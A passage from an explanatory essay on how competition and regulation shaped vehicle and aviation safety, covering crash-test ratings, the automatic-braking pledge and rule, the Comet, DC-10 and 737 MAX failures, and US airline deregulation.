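The S40 proved the carmakers wrong about what was possible, but five months is too short to redesign a car's structure, so Volvo must have done most of the work before the first ratings appeared. Renault is a better example of a company responding to the ratings. Its Laguna earned only three stars, and Renault then made safety a priority for later models, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and in June 2001 a redesigned Laguna became the first car to earn it. The European Commission's *Car safety* notes that some people still thought five stars too hard for a very small car until Renault's Modus earned them in November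 2004.

The Rover 100 is the clearest case of a rating affecting sales. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that Rover withdrew the car soon after the test because the results had put off so many buyers. But the Rover 100 was an old design, previously sold as the Metro, and might not have lasted much longer anyway. One failed model is also weak evidence of how many buyers care about the difference between three stars and four. Carmakers evidently thought the ratings mattered, since they began to use them in their advertisements. A company that fears losing buyers may improve its cars even if few would have left.

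The early tests also measured how well cars protected pedestrians, which buyers had little selfish reason to care about. None of the seven cars scored more than two points on this measure.

### The small-overlap test

By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, the moderate-overlap test, so the test no longer gave carmakers much reason to improve. But drivers were still dying in "small-overlap" crashes, which involve only the outer edge of the car's front. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that these made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings.

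IIHS therefore added a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This resembles hitting a tree or clipping the corner of an oncoming car. The test is severe because the barrier can miss the main rails that absorb energy in other frontal crashes, so the impact can crush the space around the driver's legs.

New vehicles failed "in droves", according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), and carmakers hurried to strengthen the front ends. I-CAR (2015), a training organisation for crash repairers, reported that carmakers extended the bumper reinforcements and tied the upper side frames into the main front rails, among other changes.

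But some carmakers strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one, the redesigned 2016 Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger as well as the driver.

Toyota said it had improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides, according to *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to do this as a short-term measure. Starting with the driver's side was reasonable, because every moving car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Still, IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

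The rating covered only the left side of the car, so it gave carmakers no reason to strengthen the right side too. Extra steel in the left front corner could raise a car's grade from poor to good, but in the right corner it added cost and weight without changing the grade. A buyer who saw a "good" rating would have had little reason to suspect that it applied to only one side.

One solution was to choose the tested side at random so that carmakers would have to reinforce both. IIHS does this in its roof-strength test and considered doing it in the small-overlap test, according to Mays in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. Instead, it introduced a separate passenger-side test. From the 2018 model year, a vehicle needed a good or acceptable result on that test to win the institute's highest award, Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reported. Carmakers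 had gained a similar incentive to protect drivers about six years earlier, in 2012.

### Did better-rated cars save lives?

IIHS later found that a driver in a vehicle with a good small-overlap rating was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. Its researchers divided driver deaths by frontal crashes reported to police, then adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics, according to *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact*.

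That is a large effect for a test that copies one kind of crash. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of drivers' deaths in frontal crashes, and the stronger structures helped only in those crashes, the structures would have had to prevent almost half of the small-overlap deaths (12 ÷ 25 = 48%) to reduce the total by 12%. This is possible, but the better-rated vehicles may also have been newer and had other improvements. IIHS was also judging the success of its own test.

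European researchers have found a similar pattern. In collisions between two cars, people in cars with more Euro NCAP stars suffered fewer fatal or severe injuries, according to *Safe passenger cars*, a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. The AA credits Euro NCAP with helping to save more than 78,000 lives between 1997 and 2017. That figure is much less certain, because European governments were also tightening safety rules during those years, and the AA helped to found the programme.

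### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control helps a driver keep control in a skid. Sensors compare the car's path with the driver's steering, and when the two differ, the system brakes individual wheels to turn the car back toward where the driver is steering. It first appeared on expensive cars in the 1990s, and the United States required it on all new light vehicles from the 2012 model year.

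NHTSA promoted stability control through its ratings programme before the mandate took full effect, but only about 70% of vehicles had it during that period, according to a later NHTSA rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The figure for rear-visibility equipment was about the same. The 70% may overstate the effect of buyer demand and ratings, since some carmakers were probably preparing for the mandate.

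Kahane's estimate that stability control saved 6,169 lives runs only to 2012, when many older cars on the road still lacked it. The mandate brought it to the remaining 30% or so of new vehicles, whose buyers had not chosen it or had not been able to. In Europe, stability control became compulsory on new cars in 2014, so ratings could no longer use it to tell them apart, and Euro NCAP stopped testing for it.

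### The 2016 promise on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, and if the driver does not brake hard enough, it applies the brakes itself. IIHS estimates that it cuts crashes into the back of another vehicle by half.

In September 2015, NHTSA and IIHS challenged carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard without waiting for a law. IIHS (2016) announced that 20 companies with more than 99% of the American market had agreed by March 2016. They had until the production year beginning in September 2022 to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded. They had three more years for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds.

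The commitment was voluntary, so no company faced a fine for breaking it. But each company sent the government yearly figures that anyone could read, and Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests cars, helped monitor progress. The figures show that progress was uneven across companies.

| Share of lighter vehicles with automatic braking | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru | 47% | 100% | 100% |
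| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

The 2017 figures come from NHTSA, and the later ones from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). All 20 companies met the deadline, and ten reached the target well ahead of it, by December 2020. Stellantis equipped 43% of its vehicles with automatic emergency braking in 2021 and 96% in 2022. GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche left a quarter or more of their vehicles without the system until the last year.

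The late rush suggests that the promise got some companies to install automatic braking when customer demand had not. But they were under other pressure too. IIHS and Consumer Reports rewarded automatic braking in their ratings, and in November 2021 Congress ordered the government to require it. The slowest companies made their largest gains after that, when they knew a mandate was coming.

The promise had a loophole for heavier vehicles because it set no separate target for them, only a 95% target for all of a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A company that made a million lighter vehicles and 30,000 heavy pickups could meet that target by fitting automatic braking to 98% of the lighter vehicles and only 6% of the pickups, for an overall share of 95.3%. The 98% and 6% are GM's figures for 2023, when it already met the overall target. By then, Ford had equipped 78% of its heavier vehicles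 and Stellantis 47%.

Stellantis was the last company to reach the final goal, after equipping all the heavier vehicles it made in the year to August 2026 with automatic emergency braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had also equipped all their heavier vehicles.

In 2016 NHTSA expected that the carmakers' promise would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a rule could. The actual lead is about six years, because carmakers kept the promise for most vehicles in 2023 and the rule that NHTSA eventually wrote does not apply until 2029. Nobody can know whether NHTSA would have written a rule earlier without the promise.

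### What the 2024 rule added

Carmakers could keep the promise with a fairly weak system. It had to slow the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass the 25 mph test even if it hit the target at 15 mph. Slowing that much removes a worthwhile 64% of the impact energy, but most deaths happen in crashes at higher speeds. The promise also did not cover pedestrians.

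NHTSA's rule of April 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, is much stricter.

| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 95% of each company's output | All new vehicles |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid any contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
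| Deadline | 2022–23 production year; 2025–26 for heavier vehicles | September 2029 |
| If a company fails | Bad publicity | It breaks the law |

In the 62 mph test, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. If the driver does nothing, the car must avoid a collision at up to 50 mph. Outside the tests, the system must brake for other vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

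NHTSA argued that the promise and its own ratings had already achieved much of what they could. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking, but only about 65% met the tougher tests in the ratings programme. NHTSA also doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrians, because the system protects someone other than the car's buyer. Pedestrian deaths had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019, and 77% happened in the dark.

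Ratings have nevertheless done more for pedestrians than that reasoning predicts. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added one at night. Carmakers then also had to protect pedestrians to win the institute's top award, which helps sell cars to people worried about their own safety. By 2026 most systems could typically detect pedestrians. The low extra cost helped, since the sensors that detect cars can often detect people too.

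NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for better software, plus a second radar for the 5% of vehicles that would need one. It estimated the benefits at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. Even if every vehicle needed the extra radar, the cost would rise only to about $1.7 billion. The case for the rule therefore depends much less on what the equipment costs than on whether it can pass the tests.

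### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, but NHTSA changed little. In January 2025 the association sued to have the rule repealed. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) calls the ban on any contact "practically impossible with available technology" and says that only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests met the requirements. The association preferred the European standard, which also accepts a system that makes a crash less severe without preventing it.

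NHTSA had already said that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided hitting the targets, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. Both statements can be true, because a car may pass several tests and fail the hardest one. The association also warned that cars tuned to avoid all contact would brake erratically. This is a serious objection, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The rule includes tests for false braking, but a few track tests cannot cover every situation on the road.

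Later evidence partly supports the carmakers' claims of impossibility, though such claims deserve some suspicion because carmakers said in 1997 that nobody could earn four stars, and Volvo did it within months. When NHTSA tested 2025 models, it found that they still struggled to avoid contact at high speeds and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, press release, 24 November 2026). The results do not show what carmakers could have achieved if they had been sure that the 2029 deadline would hold. They had reason to doubt it from early 2025, when the new administration began to review the rule and the court put the lawsuit on hold. The case was still on hold in April 2026, when *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described carmakers as "in limbo".

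The press release announced only a proposal, despite its title. NHTSA wants to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA issues a final decision. NHTSA has also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so it could still change other parts of the standard as well as the deadline.

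Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary and says that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But that figure includes systems that barely meet the 2016 promise, so it is a poor guide to how many cars could pass the new tests. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if many carmakers met the standard early, or if they could not have met it by 2029 anyway.

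## Rival aircraft makers and the Comet, DC-10 and 737 MAX

New aircraft, unlike new cars, need FAA-style certification, which should stop a maker from cutting safety to beat a rival. The de Havilland Comet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX all passed it, but had fatal crashes within three years of entering service because of design faults. All three makers were racing against competitors at the time.

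### The race to build the first jet airliner

In 1939 the Douglas DC-3, an American design, carried 90% of the world's airline passengers. Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale* describes how British planners hoped to end that dominance after the war by using the jet engine, a technology in which Britain led. De Havilland began designing a jet airliner, the Comet, in September 1946. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, ordered it in January 1947, two and a half years before the first one flew. The Comet first flew two weeks before Canada's Avro Jetliner, and on 2 May 1952 it became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised at 460 mph, over 100 mph faster than any propeller airliner.

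Jet engines burned so much fuel at low altitude that the Comet's structure had to be as light as possible and the plane had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To let passengers breathe, the cabin held air at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure, about 50% more than the usual difference. The cabin stretched and shrank on every flight. Repeated stretching can cause fatigue, in which cracks grow in metal under a load it could easily bear once.

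De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to hold 2.5 times its working pressure, more than any country required. British rules called for a cabin designed to hold twice its working pressure and tested at about 1.33 times, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland tested two large sections of the cabin at double pressure, and believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in normal use. The Air Registration Board, which examined British aircraft for certification, believed the same.

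### Why the fatigue test misled de Havilland

Around mid-1952, as the Comet entered service, British engineers began to realise that pressure cabins needed their own fatigue tests. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that makers pressurise a test cabin 15,000 times. De Havilland then took the front section it had already tested for strength and pressurised it about 16,000 more times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after some 18,000 pressurisations in all. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the result looked like ample proof of safety.

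But the earlier strength tests had changed the metal. Government researchers later estimated that normal pressure put a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch on the skin at the corner of a window. Doubling the pressure would in theory have raised this to 86,000, well above the 65,000 at which the alloy breaks, but the metal at the corners stretched permanently instead. After that, normal pressure put less stress on the corners, and the test section lasted far longer than an ordinary Comet could. De Havilland never pressurised the Comets it sold to double their working pressure, so they lacked this accidental protection.

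| Comet cabin | Earlier test at double pressure? | Pressurisations before it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | About 18,000 |
| Complete aircraft in a government water tank | No | 3,060 |
| Aircraft that crashed near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Aircraft that crashed near Naples | No | 900 |

R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that overloading a cabin might lengthen its life, but thought that 18,000 pressurisations left a wide enough margin. The inquiry judged this reasonable given what engineers then knew, but the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the overloaded test section a "significant misstep". A new section would probably have cracked much sooner, before the crashes at Elba and Naples.

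### The Comet's return to service

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an Indian court blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. BOAC immediately stopped its Comet flights. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board listed the possible causes, with fire as the most likely, and ordered many modifications. It considered fatigue in the wings but did not suspect the cabin's main structure, which de Havilland's engineers thought their test had shown to be safe.

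The Air Safety Board, which advised the government, admitted that nobody had found the cause. It still recommended that the Comet return to service, because it thought that, with the modifications, "everything humanly possible" had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The minister withdrew the Comet's certificate only after this crash.

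The grounding was expensive for BOAC and embarrassing for Britain, which hoped to lead the jet age, so there were strong reasons to resume flights quickly. But nobody suggested to the inquiry that any company or official had knowingly taken unnecessary risks. The officials' mistake was to accept a long list of guesses in place of an explanation. The Comets had flown fewer than 25,000 hours by then, and two had already broken up in the air.

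The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, found the cause by submerging a whole Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumping extra water into its cabin. If the cabin had been filled with air instead, it would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split after a further 1,830 simulated ones. Cabins built to the same drawings can differ in life by at least nine to one, so the failures at Elba and Naples, after far fewer flights, were consistent with the same cause.

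Wreckage from the Elba crash showed that the Comet's cabin first split beside a roof window for radio aerials. As Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out, the well-known story that square passenger windows caused the crashes is therefore wrong, although stress was also dangerously high around other openings.

The inquiry also considered who should check a maker's work. The Air Registration Board let approved makers use their own inspectors, and about 84 of the Board's staff supervised the system. Critics wanted every inspector to answer to the Board. The inquiry rejected this and called the existing system "essentially satisfactory", because it gave makers a sense of responsibility for their aircraft. This was a fair conclusion for the Comet, since independent inspectors would have compared the aircraft with the same drawings and would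 probably have held the same mistaken belief about fatigue.

### What Boeing and Douglas learned from it

Britain published the Comet inquiry's report in 1955. According to Aerossurance, de Havilland described the findings in its company magazine and discussed them with organisations abroad. From July 1956, British rules required makers to fatigue-test a complete cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

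The Comet had a "safe-life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. Boeing gave its 707 a "fail-safe" design, with extra structure to carry the load if a part failed and features to stop cracks from spreading. It is unclear how much of this Boeing learned from the Comet. The 707's prototype flew on 15 July 1954, three weeks after the Comet split in the tank and months before the inquiry reported, so its basic design must have predated both. But the 707 did not enter service until 1958, which left Boeing time to use the findings in the version it sold.

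People often say that Boeing or Douglas would have made the same mistake if de Havilland had not made it first. The claim comes from John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, who said that representatives of the American companies had admitted this privately. His account is second-hand, and he had reason to defend the Comet. Other makers could easily have underestimated the stress at a window, since de Havilland used standard methods. But a fail-safe cabin is more likely to survive a crack its designers did not predict, so the same mistake might not have had the same result.

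De Havilland bore most of the losses from the Comet crashes, while its rivals could use the lessons for free. Its redesigned Comet 4 began transatlantic flights on 4 October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed 22 days later. Boeing built 855 of its 707s, while de Havilland built only 77 Comet 4s. The 707 was much larger, so it might have outsold the Comet even if no Comet had crashed.

### The DC-10's cargo door

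In the late 1960s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each developed a three-engine wide-body airliner and competed to sell it to the same airlines. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971 and Lockheed's TriStar in April 1972.

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against it and only its latches kept it shut. Once the latches had closed, a baggage handler pulled down a handle that slid locking pins into place. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins should have blocked the handle. But according to PilotFriend, an aviation website, forcing the handle hard enough could bend the linkage inside the door. The handle would then close, and switches would signal that the door was locked when it was not.

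On 12 June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, damaging the control cables that ran beneath it. The crew still landed the plane, and all 67 people aboard survived, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 N103AA, Monday 12 June 1972*.

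The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* blamed the accident on improperly engaged cargo door latches and noted that the design let the door appear closed when it was not. The NTSB recommended a lock that could not close unless the pins were fully engaged, as well as protection for the cabin floor against a sudden loss of pressure in the hold.

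### The gentlemen's agreement

The FAA's regional office began to prepare an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey to keep flying an aircraft. The directive would have forced McDonnell Douglas and the airlines to change the door, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. But the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, and Jackson McGowen, the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, agreed that a directive was unnecessary. The company would instead issue service bulletins, which set out changes for airlines to make but have no legal force. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) and MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* give similar accounts of this "gentlemen's agreement".

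PilotFriend, a hobbyists' website, also reports that McGowen worried about the directive's effect on sales. The source is weak evidence of his motive, but the claim is easy to believe, because an airline choosing between the DC-10 and the TriStar would surely have noticed a public order to fix the DC-10's door. Competition gave McGowen a reason to want a quiet repair, but it did not oblige Shaffer to agree. However, the law at the time required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it, a duty that Congress removed in 1996.

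Convair built the DC-10's fuselage under contract. Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at Convair, predicted in a memo that cargo doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the changes.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into a forest, killing all 346 people aboard. According to the FAA, the door lacked a support plate that would have stopped anyone from forcing the handle shut, although McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the company had fitted one.

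The false record complicates the case against the informal agreement, because a directive in 1972 might have produced the same false entry. But the FAA supervised compliance with directives, and the airline would have had a legal duty to make sure the work was complete, so a directive would have given two more chances to notice the missing plate.

After the Paris crash, the FAA (1974) made several of McDonnell Douglas's service bulletins compulsory, including one on the wiring of the door latches, a step it could have taken two years earlier. It had amended another order four times by December 1975, according to *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975). In 1975 the FAA also required changes to the floors of other makers' wide-body airliners, including the Lockheed TriStar and the Boeing 747, so Lockheed and Boeing had to act on a rival's accident whether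 or not doing so would help them sell aircraft.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. But in the summer of 2011 American Airlines, one of Boeing's most loyal customers, prepared to order hundreds of Airbuses, and Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 instead, which was quicker and cheaper. Because the FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, it could approve the 737 MAX as an amended version without applying every newer rule to the whole aircraft.

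Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off their normal flights. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote about such a requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

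The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, which can make a wing lose lift, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

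The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots pulled the nose back up without switching off the motor that moved the tail, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within four seconds. But the House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing rejected a warning light for MCAS and had references to it removed from pilots' material. The company also failed to deal properly with internal safety concerns, as AirInsight (2020) notes in a summary of the committee's findings.

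Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the maker's staff often know the design best. But these employees had to protect the public interest while Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict among the committee's five main factors, along with production pressure and a "culture of concealment".

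The Comet inquiry approved of makers' inspectors checking whether an aircraft matched its drawings. Delegation went further on the 737 MAX, where Boeing's employees also helped decide whether the design itself was safe. A conflict of interest is more dangerous when judging a design's safety, because there is no drawing to check the answer against.

On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three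 days later, after most other regulators had done so.

British officials sent the Comet back into service without knowing what was wrong with it. The FAA had less excuse for letting the MAX keep flying, because within weeks of the first crash it knew about the fault and had estimated how dangerous it was.

### Boeing's defence

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing had expected pilots to treat a false activation of MCAS like any other unwanted movement of the tail, for which they already had a procedure. It also had a safety reason to keep the MAX similar to older 737s, because pilots who move between versions are less likely to make mistakes if the planes handle alike. Indonesian investigators found errors by Lion Air's maintenance staff and crew as well as faults in the plane's design.

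These arguments help explain how competent engineers could have approved MCAS, but they do not justify leaving it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing was relying on pilots to identify the problem within seconds, yet it had not told them the system existed.

The House committee concluded that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" because an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice in five months. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed both Boeing and the FAA, whose oversight they called "grossly insufficient". The FAA also lacked information it needed to apply the rules well, because Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without making sure that all the relevant FAA officials knew.

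### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required aircraft makers to give the FAA full information about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA could still delegate certification work to company employees, but the act gave it more control over which employees could act on its behalf and introduced fines for managers who put improper pressure on them.

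On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the bolts. Boeing could not find any record of the work, whereas McDonnell Douglas's paperwork had described a part that was not there.

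The 2020 law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, so it could do little about a mistake on the production line. After the blowout, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX and put more of its own inspectors in the factories. These measures came closer than the law had to what critics of Britain's inspection system wanted in 1954.

### Did rivalry cause these failures?

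The Comet is the weakest case for blaming competition. De Havilland tested its cabin beyond what any country required, and the regulator made the same mistake as the company. But the race to be first did affect the timing. British engineers began to understand the risk of cabin fatigue at about the time the Comet carried its first passengers. If de Havilland had been in less of a hurry, they might have begun to understand it before the aircraft entered service.

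Before the DC-10 crash in Paris and the MAX crash in Ethiopia, people in the industry had seen the danger, and the FAA had the power to act. Competition explains why McDonnell Douglas wanted to avoid a public FAA order and why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. But most companies face such commercial pressure, and certification exists partly to counter it. Weak regulation therefore better explains why known faults stayed in service.

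Airbus competed with Boeing and also promised airlines that their pilots would need little retraining. But the A320 was about 20 years younger than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines. It also had three sensors measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so its computers could compare their readings. Airbus had little to learn from MCAS, because its aircraft did not depend on a single sensor as MCAS did.

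Boeing's decision was also a commercial mistake. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion. It had about 5,000 MAXs on order when the grounding began, so simulator training would have cost it only about $5 billion even if it had given every airline Southwest's discount of $1 million per plane. Rivalry made the smaller cost feel urgent, because Boeing would have to pay it on every sale, while a crash seemed unlikely.

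The Comet, DC-10 and 737 MAX are famous because of their disasters, so they are not evidence of how often races between aircraft makers end badly. The TriStar and the A320neo were developed in the same races as the DC-10 and the MAX, without a comparable failure.

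## Airline competition before and after deregulation

McDonnell Douglas tried to keep the FAA from imposing costly requirements on the DC-10, and Boeing did the same with the 737 MAX. In the 1920s, by contrast, American aircraft makers had asked the government to regulate them.

### An industry that wanted rules

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the United States had no pilot licences, no aircraft inspections and no federal rules for flying. Barnstormers, pilots who performed stunts at county fairs, dominated the business. In 1923, they had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people, according to Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*.

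The industry's trade body counted 1,200 civilian aircraft in 1922, half of them run by established companies. Those companies had 12 accidents, while independent "gypsy" pilots had 122, according to Time's *Dangerous Gypsies*. The trade body had an interest in showing this contrast, and the counts aren't adjusted for how much each group flew, but these problems are unlikely to account for a tenfold gap.

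Barnstormers' crashes also hurt the established companies, because people who associated flying with death would not buy airline tickets. Aircraft makers wanted federal safety standards to win the public's trust. They may also have wanted less competition. Barnstormers flew old military aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars, and strict inspection would ground many of those planes while the makers were trying to sell new ones. Barnstormers opposed licensing because they feared it would put them out of business.

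Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate, since the manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby often disagreed about what to do. A 1925 law that paid private companies to carry airmail then attracted large investors, who had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

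The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the commerce secretary to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and promote aviation. Bauranov puts the fatal accident rate at 100 per 100 million miles by the end of the 1920s and about a tenth of that in the 1930s, but gives no source for these round figures. Better engines and all-metal aircraft were also arriving in those years, so the Act probably explains only part of the decline.

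Airlines later sought limits on competition among themselves. *The Effects of Airline Deregulation on Airline Safety* (De Jager, 1993) reports that after a series of crashes in the mid-1930s, their trade association told Congress that unfair competition was endangering the public. A 1938 law created the Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited competition over fares and routes for the next forty years. Those limits also protected airlines' profits, so airlines had a financial reason to argue that competition was unsafe.

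### The test of 1978

In 1978 Congress began to deregulate airline fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. If the airlines had been right in the 1930s that competition undermined safety, flying should have become more dangerous.

Critics expected price competition to reduce spending on maintenance and training, because passengers notice a cheaper fare but not a postponed repair. John Nance, who wrote a book on the subject in 1986, argued that an airline's head of maintenance would struggle to resist cuts, since nobody could say how much risk each one added. An airline close to bankruptcy had an even stronger temptation to cut, because it would save money at once and bankruptcy would shield its owners from much of the cost of a crash.

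In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, half of the respondents said that deregulation had greatly affected safety, and 10% said that their airline frequently pressed them to fly when equipment required by the rules was not working. The union was not a neutral source, but Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to see harm, as one would expect if financial pressure was the cause.

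The FAA also monitored airlines less closely. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5.

Accidents did not increase after deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, reports that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

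The 54% figure makes deregulation look better than it should, because accident rates were already falling quickly, by 8.2% a year in the 1970s according to Savage. If the rate had fallen that fast for ten years and then stopped falling in 1978, the average for the next ten years would still have been about a third lower than for the previous ten.

Using data up to 1996, Savage found that accidents per flight levelled off after about 1980, well above the level expected from the earlier trend. Savage thinks this is more likely to have happened because the large gains from jets and better air traffic control had run out than because deregulation had stalled progress, and that airlines would probably have kept the same successful aircraft under regulation too. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what a regulated industry would have done in the 1980s.

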